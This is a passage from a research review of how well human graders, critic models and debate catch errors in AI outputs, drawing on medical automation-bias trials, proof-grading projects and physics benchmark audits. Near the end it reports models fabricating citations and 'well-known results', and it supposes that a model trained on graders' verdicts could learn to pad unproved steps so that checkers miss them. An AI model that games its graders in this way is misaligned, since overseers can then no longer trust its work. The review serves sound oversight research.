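In signal detection terms, this is a d′ of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7. The experts could tell sound ratings from planted errors to some extent but were quite reluctant to disagree. With the same d′ and a neutral criterion, they would have caught about 71% of the errors but wrongly flagged about 29% of the sound ratings.

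The experts revised just 21% of their own ratings where the judge had a planted error and 17% where it was sound. Keeping their ratings was mostly sensible where there was a planted error, because an expert who thinks the judge is wrong has no reason to change a rating they have already given. Only about 11 of the 312 ratings moved towards a planted error. But if the judge's rating stands unless somebody overrides it, an expert who notices an error and does nothing leaves it uncorrected.

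Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors that people could not verify from the video, so the catch rate would probably be lower for errors that require specialist knowledge. In one biology video, the narrator placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI judge caught the error, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The experts had experience in teaching but not necessarily in biology. No non-experts took the planted-error test, so it is unclear how much the teaching experience helped.

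### Whether reasoning traces help

Many models can show a reasoning trace, the intermediate steps they write before an answer. A trace gives graders more to check, although it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested six ways of presenting traces. They recruited 50 participants through announcements in university classes and gave them problems in arithmetic, logic or factual reasoning. Some of the traces contained a single planted error.

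| How the model presented its reasoning | Located the planted error | False alarms on sound traces | Preferred this format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Smaller problems solved in order | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
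| A reusable template applied to the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

People located errors best in the plain step-by-step traces, but slightly more of them preferred the format with a plan, so asking graders which format helps them most is a poor way to choose one.

The smaller differences may be due to chance. Each participant judged each format once in this part of the study, so a format received at most 50 judgements, split between sound and flawed traces. The difference between false alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% reflects only a few judgements. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, so they could have found some errors by noticing that one trace contradicted another.

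The experiment does not show whether having a trace is better than having none, because no group saw only a final answer. Even the direct-answer format included something in which the researchers could plant a localised error. Lim and colleagues also did not compare participants by expertise.

Their traces had fewer than four steps on average, whereas a model working on a difficult problem may produce pages of reasoning. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who had tried to find errors in longer traces described them as repetitive and hard to follow, especially when the model corrected itself or changed direction. Some checked the plan first, some checked the key assumptions, and others looked for repetition. Several resorted to web searches, and one wanted a tool that would go through each step and flag possible errors.

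## Experiments in which graders get AI help

Because people miss many of a model's errors, a developer might give its graders help from a second model. That model could mark suspicious passages, suggest a verdict or write a critique. But it will also make mistakes, and graders may show what psychologists call automation bias, following its advice when their own judgement would have been better.

Most of the careful tests come from medicine, where researchers can deliberately give doctors wrong advice on cases whose diagnosis they already know.

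### Wrong advice and experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale and showed them suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice | Gap in points |
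|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 |

Experience reduced the effect of wrong advice, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with it. The difference between their accuracy with right and wrong advice doesn't show how much harm the wrong advice did, because, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, the study did not compare these results with reading without AI. If they would have rated 70% of the mammograms correctly by themselves, for example, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 25 points and right advice raised it by 12.

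*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes readings done without AI help. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries), and on some scans the AI marked one that was not there. With these false marks, inexperienced readers called a scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI help. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

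Experienced readers may be more vulnerable to an AI tool's missed cancers than to its false alarms. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers the tool missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. On 14 healthy mammograms the tool wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

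Readers may have become more accurate when the AI made false marks because each mark came with a suspicion score, and a low score reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, scored between 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers had raised a false alarm on it without AI, and only two did so with AI. Alternatively, readers may have become less willing to report cancer in general when they had the tool, which would both lower sensitivity and raise specificity.

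When a critic model finds nothing wrong with a report, graders could become more likely to miss errors in it, as radiologists can miss cancers that software leaves unmarked on a mammogram. Developers testing a critic should measure how many errors graders catch when it flags nothing, as well as how they respond to its false alarms.

### Who gains from AI advice

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020), 302 people, mostly dermatologists, from 41 countries diagnosed photographs of skin lesions before and after seeing AI advice. When the AI gave a probability for each of seven possible diagnoses, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. Giving only the probability that the lesion was malignant did not help, and neither did showing similar images with known diagnoses. The probability of malignancy doesn't tell people which of the seven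 diagnoses to choose, so advice has to be relevant to the specific decision the grader is making.

The researchers then altered the AI's probabilities to favour a wrong diagnosis. The 155 people in this test had a median gain of 9.5% with the normal advice and a median loss of 6.3% with the altered advice, and every experience group was vulnerable. This loss is much smaller than the gaps in the mammography study, perhaps because participants had to give their own diagnosis before seeing the advice. The two studies differ in many other ways, so only a direct test could confirm this explanation.

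Experts gained 13.4 points from the AI's advice when they were unsure of their first diagnosis and nothing when they were confident. Tschandl and colleagues, who measured confidence by response time, suggest that confident experts should ignore the AI. That rule would be riskier in fields where confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. For the British pathologists described earlier, it would have left most of the serious errors unchecked.

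Less experienced people gained more on average, but experience accounted for only about 3% of the variation in gains (a correlation of −0.18). In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) found that years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict which of 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays would benefit.

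Radiologists' unaided skill did not predict how much they benefited from AI either. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same cases, weaker radiologists appeared to gain much more from AI, but the link was no longer significant when they used separate cases for the two measurements. Using the same cases can mislead because a radiologist who does badly on them partly through bad luck will usually do better the next time, with or without help. A developer who gives AI help to its lowest-scoring graders and then sees their scores improve could likewise credit the AI for improvement that would have happened anyway.

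The AI's accuracy mattered more. Yu and colleagues compared the probabilities, from 0 to 100, that radiologists and the AI gave with those of an expert panel. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the panel's, its advice reduced the radiologists' average error by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points from the panel's, which was rare, its advice increased their error by 16.8 points.

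### Why good advice may not help

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), a larger analysis by some of the same researchers, found that AI predictions did not improve the average performance of 227 radiologists, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. The radiologists did move their estimates towards the AI's, which helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain.

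Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated the two as independent evidence even though both came largely from the same X-ray.

A numerical example shows the second mistake. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the image. A radiologist sees a shadow and estimates an 80% chance of disease, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the AI also says 80%. If their evidence were independent, the odds would multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%. If both estimates rest entirely on the same shadow, the AI's estimate adds no information and the probability is still 80%.

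People can therefore give an AI too little weight on average and still be too sure when it agrees with them. A grader and a critic model might both approve a report because it is well written and its figures look plausible. Their agreement would be much weaker evidence than agreement between two checks that used different information, such as one of the write-up and one of the experiment's logs.

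These results also mean that worse performance on cases where the AI's advice is wrong does not by itself prove irrational trust. Someone who gave the advice exactly the right weight would still make some errors by following it, and would accept them because the advice helps more often than it hurts.

### Physicians with language models

Language models give doctors an argument along with an answer, which might help them check the answer or might simply persuade them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 to half of 50 physicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

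A later trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested deliberately wrong advice on 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

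In one trial, physicians who received sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. Those whose recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the cases in which they appeared, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower on average. The trial had no group without AI, so some of that difference may come from the lack of good advice rather than from harm done by bad advice.

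Doctors may also agree with a wrong suggestion because they would have made the same mistake anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this in 260 spoken consultations between thirteen Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only some.

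When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of the doctors' first diagnoses agreed with it when they could see it, compared with 38.8% when they could not. Only this 17-point difference could reflect the assistant's influence, and it was not statistically significant. Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the correct diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

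### Explanations and warnings

Showing a model's reasoning seems likely to help people catch its mistakes. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three formats of GPT-4 advice on 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases.

| Format of the advice | Model's first diagnosis correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed the model when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
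|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning helps physicians identify and correct its errors, but their figures give this limited support. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when it came with step-by-step reasoning as when it was a bare diagnosis. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, so part of the gain may come from better advice. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning persisted when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but not when they kept only the cases on which all three advice formats were equally right or wrong.

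Radiologists did worst with the ranked list, even though doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses. Perhaps the list made them think the model had already considered the alternatives. The comparison is rough, since the model made only four to seven errors in each format and not always on the same cases.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians saw a model's answer and then its reasoning. The reasoning did not undo the effect of a misleading answer, although the estimates are too imprecise to show how large that effect was.

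Direct warnings have done better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training saw ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations that contained serious errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

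These physicians may have become more critical, or they may just have followed the traffic light. If they followed it, a green light beside a wrong recommendation could do more harm than no light.

### The Swedish screening trial

AI support improved the results of breast cancer screening in a Swedish trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI.

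Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* compares two groups. In one, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. Using the software reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
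| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed after a clear screening | 82 | 93 |

AI support cut the miss rate from 26.2% to 19.5% without causing more false alarms. The number of cancers that appeared after a clear screening fell by only 12%, which was not statistically significant.

The two results fit together because sensitivity also depends on how many cancers the screening finds. The figures in the table imply that screening found about 339 cancers with AI and 262 without it. If as many cancers had appeared later with AI as without it (93), sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. Without AI, some of the extra cancers might have appeared only after the two-year follow-up, and some might never have caused harm. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that AI support increases the number of cancers found than that it reduces the number of dangerous cancers missed.

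### Why wrong advice can harm and the system still help

The trial measured the combined effect of good and bad advice. For sensitivity, that is:

net change = (share of cancers the AI marks × gain on those) − (share it misses × loss on those)

In Taib's study, readers lost 32 points of sensitivity on the cancers that the AI missed. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers, or 35%. At that rate, readers would need to gain 17 points on the other cancers to offset that loss. If the AI missed only 10%, a gain of less than 4 points would be enough. Experiments that supply a lot of wrong advice are good for measuring the harm per error, but they can't show whether a system does more harm than good in use.

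The way the Swedish clinics used the AI probably helped too. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes three uses of AI in screening: replacing one of the two radiologists, sorting mammograms by risk, and advising radiologists as they read. Advice during reading influences their judgement most directly. The Swedish system combined this advice with sorting, so the software could direct a second radiologist to the mammograms most likely to show cancer. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

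A critic model may not work as well in a developer's own grading as it did in an experiment. To find out, the developer would have to test graders and critic together on outputs with the usual rate of errors. It would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the critic or the model being graded, because a new model may make errors that the old critic misses.

### AI-written critiques

Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had a model point out flaws in written answers, mainly summaries, and showed its critiques to graders. Graders who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws, according to Recchia and colleagues, and took only slightly longer. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but graders also reported more serious ones.

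Some of the model's critiques probably replaced the graders' own work. Graders used about as many of the model's critiques as they had written without help. If the total number of critiques rose by only half, they wrote about half as many of their own as before. They edited just 15% of the model's critiques that they used.

OpenAI then trained models to criticise code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) report in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that these critics caught more bugs than the contractors the company paid to review code. When the code contained errors a model had made naturally, people preferred the critic's review to the human one 63% of the time. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that graders had rated "flawless".

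But the critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so the people helped mainly by rejecting false alarms. The study relied on human evaluators to count the bugs, so its counts may leave out errors that both the critics and the evaluators overlooked.

Newer models have since outperformed individual graders by a wide margin on some tasks, as GPT-5 did when it checked the medical chatbots' answers.

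Other research tries to make the answers themselves easier to check. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Kirchner and colleagues on school mathematics, in which one model learned to write correct solutions, another learned to write wrong but convincing ones, and a weaker model learned to tell them apart. People could check the resulting explanations more easily than those produced by training only for correct answers, but the solutions were somewhat less accurate. School mathematics is far easier to check than most of the work developers now need graders for.

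### Debate with human judges

A critic can mislead a grader who can't check its claims. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and each can expose the other's mistakes. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending it, so that a judge who knows less than either model could still pick the right answer.

In the main experiments, human judges answered questions about stories they could not read in full. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues used people as debaters and found that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% when a single person argued for an answer that was wrong in half of the cases. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between models raised human judges' accuracy to 88%, from 60% without debate.

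In a 2022 experiment by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, however, judges who read an argument for each answer and a rebuttal of each argument did no better than judges who read no arguments.

Recchia and colleagues also question whether the successes would extend to harder problems. The judges in the story experiments lacked information that a debater could supply by quoting the text. But judges who lack expertise may not understand a quotation or know which debater has interpreted it correctly. A model may also identify a right answer from patterns it can't explain, which may make the wrong answer easier to defend.

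### What people add

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

The AI was better than most of the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, but the radiologists could still contribute. They made better diagnoses when they could see the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI advice. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's advice with their own judgment, many more cases would be worth giving to both.

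This suggests using graders for cases where they have information the critic lacks, such as what the client really wanted or how an experiment was run. The critic can handle the cases where it is reliable, provided the developer knows which those are.

Even the best AI judges still make mistakes when assessing research designs. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took 1,858 experiment designs from published machine learning papers and made a second version of each with a single flaw, such as tuning one method more than the method it is compared with. The median design had about 1,050 words, and the edit changed only 2% of them. Models judged each pair in both orders and earned credit only if they picked the sounder version both times.

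Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of the pairs, where guessing would give 25%. Fable 5 scored 79.6%, excluding the pairs it refused to judge. Models sometimes chose a flawed design because it was more specific or followed common practice. In one case, a model identified that a design leaked information it should have hidden, but still chose that design because the leak was disclosed.

These scores understate how well models catch ordinary flaws, because the researchers removed pairs that some models had found easy. The researchers also estimate that only 86% of the pairs are valid. If Opus 5 guessed on the invalid pairs, its score implies that it was right on about 87% of the valid ones.

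Most of the errors came from models changing their answer when the order changed. The best models were right on 86% to 88% of individual readings. This implies that Opus 5 contradicted itself on roughly 16% to 20% of the pairs and chose wrongly both times on only 2% to 6%. An overseer who sent people only the pairs on which the model contradicted itself would therefore catch most of its errors. These contradictions are a far better warning of error than the pathologists' confidence ratings were.

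The method needs a sound version of the same design for comparison, but an overseer checking a new experiment has only one design. The benchmark also has no human scores on the same choice, so it does not show whether experts would catch the flaws the models missed.

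## What happened when experts graded frontier outputs

When people grade the real work of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), there is no list of planted errors to check the graders against. Instead, researchers usually have two graders judge the same output and count how often they agree. Several groups have done this with mathematical proofs. Mathematicians can disagree even about short proofs by humans, but their standards are similar enough that many disagreements turn out to happen because one of them made a mistake.

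### How many errors two judges can hide

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 competition problems, mostly at high-school level. Thirteen judges marked the proofs correct or incorrect. All of them had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. They had the official solution when one was available and could decline a proof they did not feel able to judge. They marked 43% of the proofs correct.

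A second judge graded about one proof in ten, and the two judges agreed on 90.4% of these. To turn this into an error rate, the researchers assumed that every judge has the same chance, p, of giving a wrong verdict and that judges err independently. Two judges then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives p = 5%, which the researchers consider low for a dataset this complex.

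But the equation assumes that judges reject good proofs as readily as they accept bad ones. When the project's coordinator went through the disagreements, most came from an error in the proof that one judge had overlooked. Suppose, then, that judges never reject a correct proof and only ever miss errors. They can disagree only about the 57% of proofs that are wrong, and if each judge misses a share m of those:

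0.096 = 0.57 × 2m(1 − m)

This gives m = 9.3%, nearly twice the first estimate, even though the agreement rate is the same. Because only about 500 proofs were graded twice, chance alone could put the figure anywhere from 7% to 12%. The 57% is based on the judges' own verdicts, which leave out the errors they missed. Allowing for those errors lowers the estimate to about 8%.

Both calculations assume that the judges miss errors independently. In practice, an error that is hard for one judge to see is usually hard for the next, and when both overlook it, they agree. The table shows two judges' verdicts on 1,000 proofs in two imaginary cases. Their misses are independent in the first case, and in the second, 60 more of the proofs contain an error that neither judge can see.

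| Per 1,000 proofs | Independent misses | 60 more errors that neither can see |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges reject the proof | 469 | 469 |
| Only one rejects it | 96 | 96 |
| Both pass it | 435 | 435 |
| Wrong proofs that both pass | 5 | 65 |
| Miss rate of each judge | 9% | 18% |

The judges' verdicts are the same in both cases, so no amount of double grading by them could distinguish the two, even though the second has twice the miss rate. Finding the extra 60 errors would take a better judge, a different method, or someone who tried to build on the result and failed.

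Model-written summaries could also have led the judges to miss the same errors. After the judges had graded several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues began giving them summaries in which o4-mini listed possible gaps without giving a verdict. The judges said this made them faster and more accurate. The researchers tested whether the judges had started agreeing more with o4-mini's own verdicts and found no significant change. But two judges who read the same summary may both check a step less carefully if it isn't mentioned, which would raise their agreement with each other.

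Even an 18% miss rate would be far below the roughly 70% of planted errors that peer reviewers miss. But the judges had an easier task, because they could reject a proof after finding a single error, however many it contained, and they often had a correct solution beside them. More than half of the proofs were wrong, so they also had little reason to expect the next one to be right. These advantages will probably disappear as models improve and attempt problems that nobody has solved.

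GPT-5 agreed with the judges' verdicts 89.3% of the time, and 90.8% when the researchers took the majority of five attempts. The judges agreed with each other about as often, so Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that models can judge such proofs as well as people. The comparison counted it against GPT-5 whenever it found an error that the human judge had overlooked. If human verdicts are 95% accurate and GPT-5's errors are unrelated to the judges' errors, its true accuracy would also be about 95%. Models had trouble judging their own proofs. For example, o3's verdicts were right on 77% of its own proofs, compared with 85% to 88% of those by the other three models in this comparison.

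The corpus also includes problems with a single numerical or algebraic answer, and on these only 59.5% of o3's correct answers came with a valid proof. A grader who checked the answer against the key and skimmed the rest would have approved the other 40% too. Graders also could not rely on the models to report their own failures, since only 114 of more than 1,700 wrong solutions included an admission that the model could not solve the problem. All but five of those were from o3.

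### Correct work that graders rejected

A proof in research mathematics may depend on a theorem the grader has never heard of, which rarely happens with competition problems. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) contains 77 research-level problems, each written by a mathematician working in the area. The mathematician who wrote a problem also grades the models' solutions to it, from 0 for no progress to 3 for a complete solution, without knowing which model wrote which.

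To test whether graders agreed, the team had several people independently grade solutions to 18 of the problems. Pairs of graders gave exactly the same score 56.2% of the time and were within one point of each other 89.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.40, which implies that graders would have given the same score about 27% of the time by chance.

When the team looked into the discrepancies, it found that the second grader had sometimes wrongly failed a solution because they did not know that a result it cited existed and applied. Schmitt and colleagues expect such false alarms to be much rarer among the main graders, who know the literature on their own problems.

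Doubting an unfamiliar theorem is still reasonable, because the models in this test often invented results. A grader who looks the theorem up can avoid both failing a correct proof and passing one that relies on an invented result. Looking things up also seems to have helped AI researchers catch more errors in chatbot answers than medical professionals did. In mathematics, though, the grader must also check that the theorem's conditions hold, and a search engine helps much less with that.

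Graders agreed much better on whether a solution was right than on what was wrong with it:

| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the end result correct? | 93.7% |
| Does the solution contain invented facts? | 74.4% |
| Does it contain a conceptual error? | 74.0% |
| Is the logic flawed? | 66.7% |

These figures exclude cases where a grader was unsure. Disagreement about the type of error may not matter if a developer trains a model on verdicts alone, but it matters a good deal if graders are supposed to tell the model or its developers what to fix.

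Schmitt and colleagues also report that a wrong solution often contains just one false claim or extra assumption, which makes the problem much easier and which the model confidently presents as a "well-known result". Sometimes several models take the same shortcut, and a grader who compares their solutions could easily mistake the agreement for evidence that they are correct.

### First Proof

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians released ten lemmas (small results used to prove larger theorems) that they had proved but not yet published. Anyone had a week to try proving them with an AI system. The project, called First Proof, at first had a message board where mathematicians discussed the solutions, but no formal grading.

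Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that five of the proofs by OpenAI's model appeared correct, as did six by Google DeepMind's Aletheia, though experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers found some solutions "nearly impossible to vet".

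The models' errors were hard to catch partly because they were unlike human ones. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that nobody who understood the words in a proof would make some of these mistakes. Models would cite a real theorem but overstate it, or make the crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Experienced referees learn to check less closely when an author handles difficult ideas fluently, because a human who can do that rarely gets the basics wrong. That habit can make them miss errors in a model's proof.

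For the second round, in June, the organisers ran the tests themselves and modelled the grading on peer review at a mathematics journal, as *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes. Each problem's author suggested referees from the same field, and the organisers recruited three for each of the ten problems. Two or three of them refereed each solution, depending on how intricate it looked, and they knew the AI systems only by animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. The referees met at Harvard for two days. They could ask one another to explain a mathematical point but had to reach their own verdicts, which the editors then combined into one.

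Some referees were unsure how to tell a minor revision from a major one. The editors suggested asking whether they would trust a competent mathematician's correction without seeing it. If so, the revision was minor and the solution passed. A developer could use the same question for code or reports, because it replaces a vague severity scale with a decision graders have to make anyway.

| Verdict | ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | UCLA system | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Princeton system |
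|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Minor revisions | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Major revisions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rejected | 2 | 4 | 4 | 9 |

ProofCouncil produced only nine solutions because of a technical fault. In all, 17 of the 39 solutions passed.

The disagreements in the editors' summaries are mostly between neighbouring grades. One referee thought a solution in computability theory was essentially flawless, and another asked for minor revisions. Referees debated whether a solution to a problem about matroids needed major revisions or deserved rejection. The solution relied on a "fact" that the model claimed was in the literature. The referees established that it was not in the literature, spent a long time working out whether it was true, and decided that it probably was but would take substantial work to prove.

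The referees agreed more than the IMProofBench graders did, perhaps because every referee worked in the field of the problem. Somebody had already solved each problem, so the referees also knew which answer was right, which graders of new research do not. Two of the Princeton system's solutions were attempted proofs of false statements, so the referees could reject them without finding the faulty step.

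Several of the errors show how specialist knowledge helped the referees. On a problem about random processes, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only *almost* everywhere, and the whole argument depended on that technical difference. All three referees rejected the solution, and the editors remark that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error. On a geometry problem, the same model quoted a theorem practically identical to the statement it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, which contains no such theorem. All three referees noticed, but someone outside the field might have accepted the claim because it came with a precise reference to a real paper.

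The referees also noticed that the solutions tended to be very detailed on routine steps and brief on the hardest ones, sometimes using a phrase like "standard arguments". A grader short of time could therefore start with the steps that have the least detail. This may stop working if developers train models on such verdicts, because a model could learn to write at equal length about steps it has not proved.

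Even correct solutions took a lot of effort to check. Moskowitz reports that some were so strange or clunky that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. One referee found no mathematical fault in a solution but still described it as very hard to check line by line. Abouzaid considered "how hard it is to check these solutions" one of the main findings of the round.

The best system solved six of the ten problems. Lauren Williams, another organiser, said in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature. If this pattern holds generally, models will make more of their errors where graders have the least published work to check the answers against.

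By October, models had improved enough to change how referees spent their time. In the third round, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven (First Proof, 2026). Thirty experts again graded the solutions, scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, fewer than were correct. The organisers also introduced negative marks to encourage systems to submit nothing rather than a wrong proof that referees would have to refute.

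### Faulty answer keys in physics

Many benchmarks avoid the need for expert referees by comparing a model's final answer with a key. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, checked how well this works. They took questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed and asked physics PhD students to decide whether the question or key was faulty, the scoring software had rejected a correct answer, or the model was wrong.

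| Benchmark | Apparent failures | Faulty question or key | Correct answer rejected | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |

On the first three benchmarks, which draw on published exercises and similar problems, 148 of the 152 apparent failures were not model errors. In one case, PHYBench's software gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key expressed the same quantity as √6P/18.

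The fourth benchmark consists of original questions written by experts, and most of the faults found in it were in the questions or answer keys. One key gives −√2 as the value of a ratio of the form (1 − cos a)/(1 − cos b). A cosine is never more than 1, so the ratio cannot be negative. The derivation was correct until an arithmetic slip in the last line, and the right answer was 2 − √2. As with a rubric, a single mistake in a key affects every answer scored with it.

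Two of the reviewers independently reviewed 196 of the cases and disagreed on the cause of failure in 56 (29%), mostly over whether it was the key or the software. On the first three benchmarks, only nine disagreements were about whether the model was wrong, and a third reviewer settled each one. Even if all nine had been decided against the model, it would have been responsible for at most 13 of the 152 failures.

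The reviewers also saw an AI-generated preliminary review of each case, which could have influenced both members of a pair in the same way. More importantly, they reviewed only apparent failures. The scoring software had accepted 252 other answers on these four benchmarks, and nobody checked whether any of those were wrong but matched a faulty key. The audit is good evidence that the benchmarks reject correct answers, but it doesn't estimate how often they accept incorrect ones.

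As models improve, faulty answer keys will account for a growing share of the apparent failures in audits like this, even if the keys get no worse. Suppose 10 of 100 questions have a wrong key, so correct answers to them count as failures. A model that solves half of the 90 sound questions has 55 apparent failures, and 10 (18%) are due to the keys. A model that solves 90% of the sound questions has 19 apparent failures, and the same 10 make up 53%. Developers who study only a strong model's failures will therefore spend much of their time on errors in their own tests. Ansari and colleagues point out that developers who train on the same keys will penalise the model for reasoning correctly.

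### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI's staff graded models on tasks from their own jobs without an answer key, judging whether they would accept each result from a colleague. No model met that standard in either round of tests, the second of which was in November 2026.

The contrast with physics, where GPT-5.6-Sol answered 79% to 95% of questions correctly after the corrections, may reflect the type of task. A physics question states which quantity to find and usually has one right answer, while Epoch's tasks required the model to decide how to run an experiment and which results mattered. Staff who run such experiments themselves were well placed to see that a token budget was too low, and nobody would have listed that mistake in an answer key before a model made it.

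These results give little information about how often the staff themselves miss flaws, because a group that rejects everything cannot approve bad work. Its graders will be tested when models produce work good enough to accept, because any flaw they overlook will then go into a published report.

### What machine-checked proof leaves to the grader

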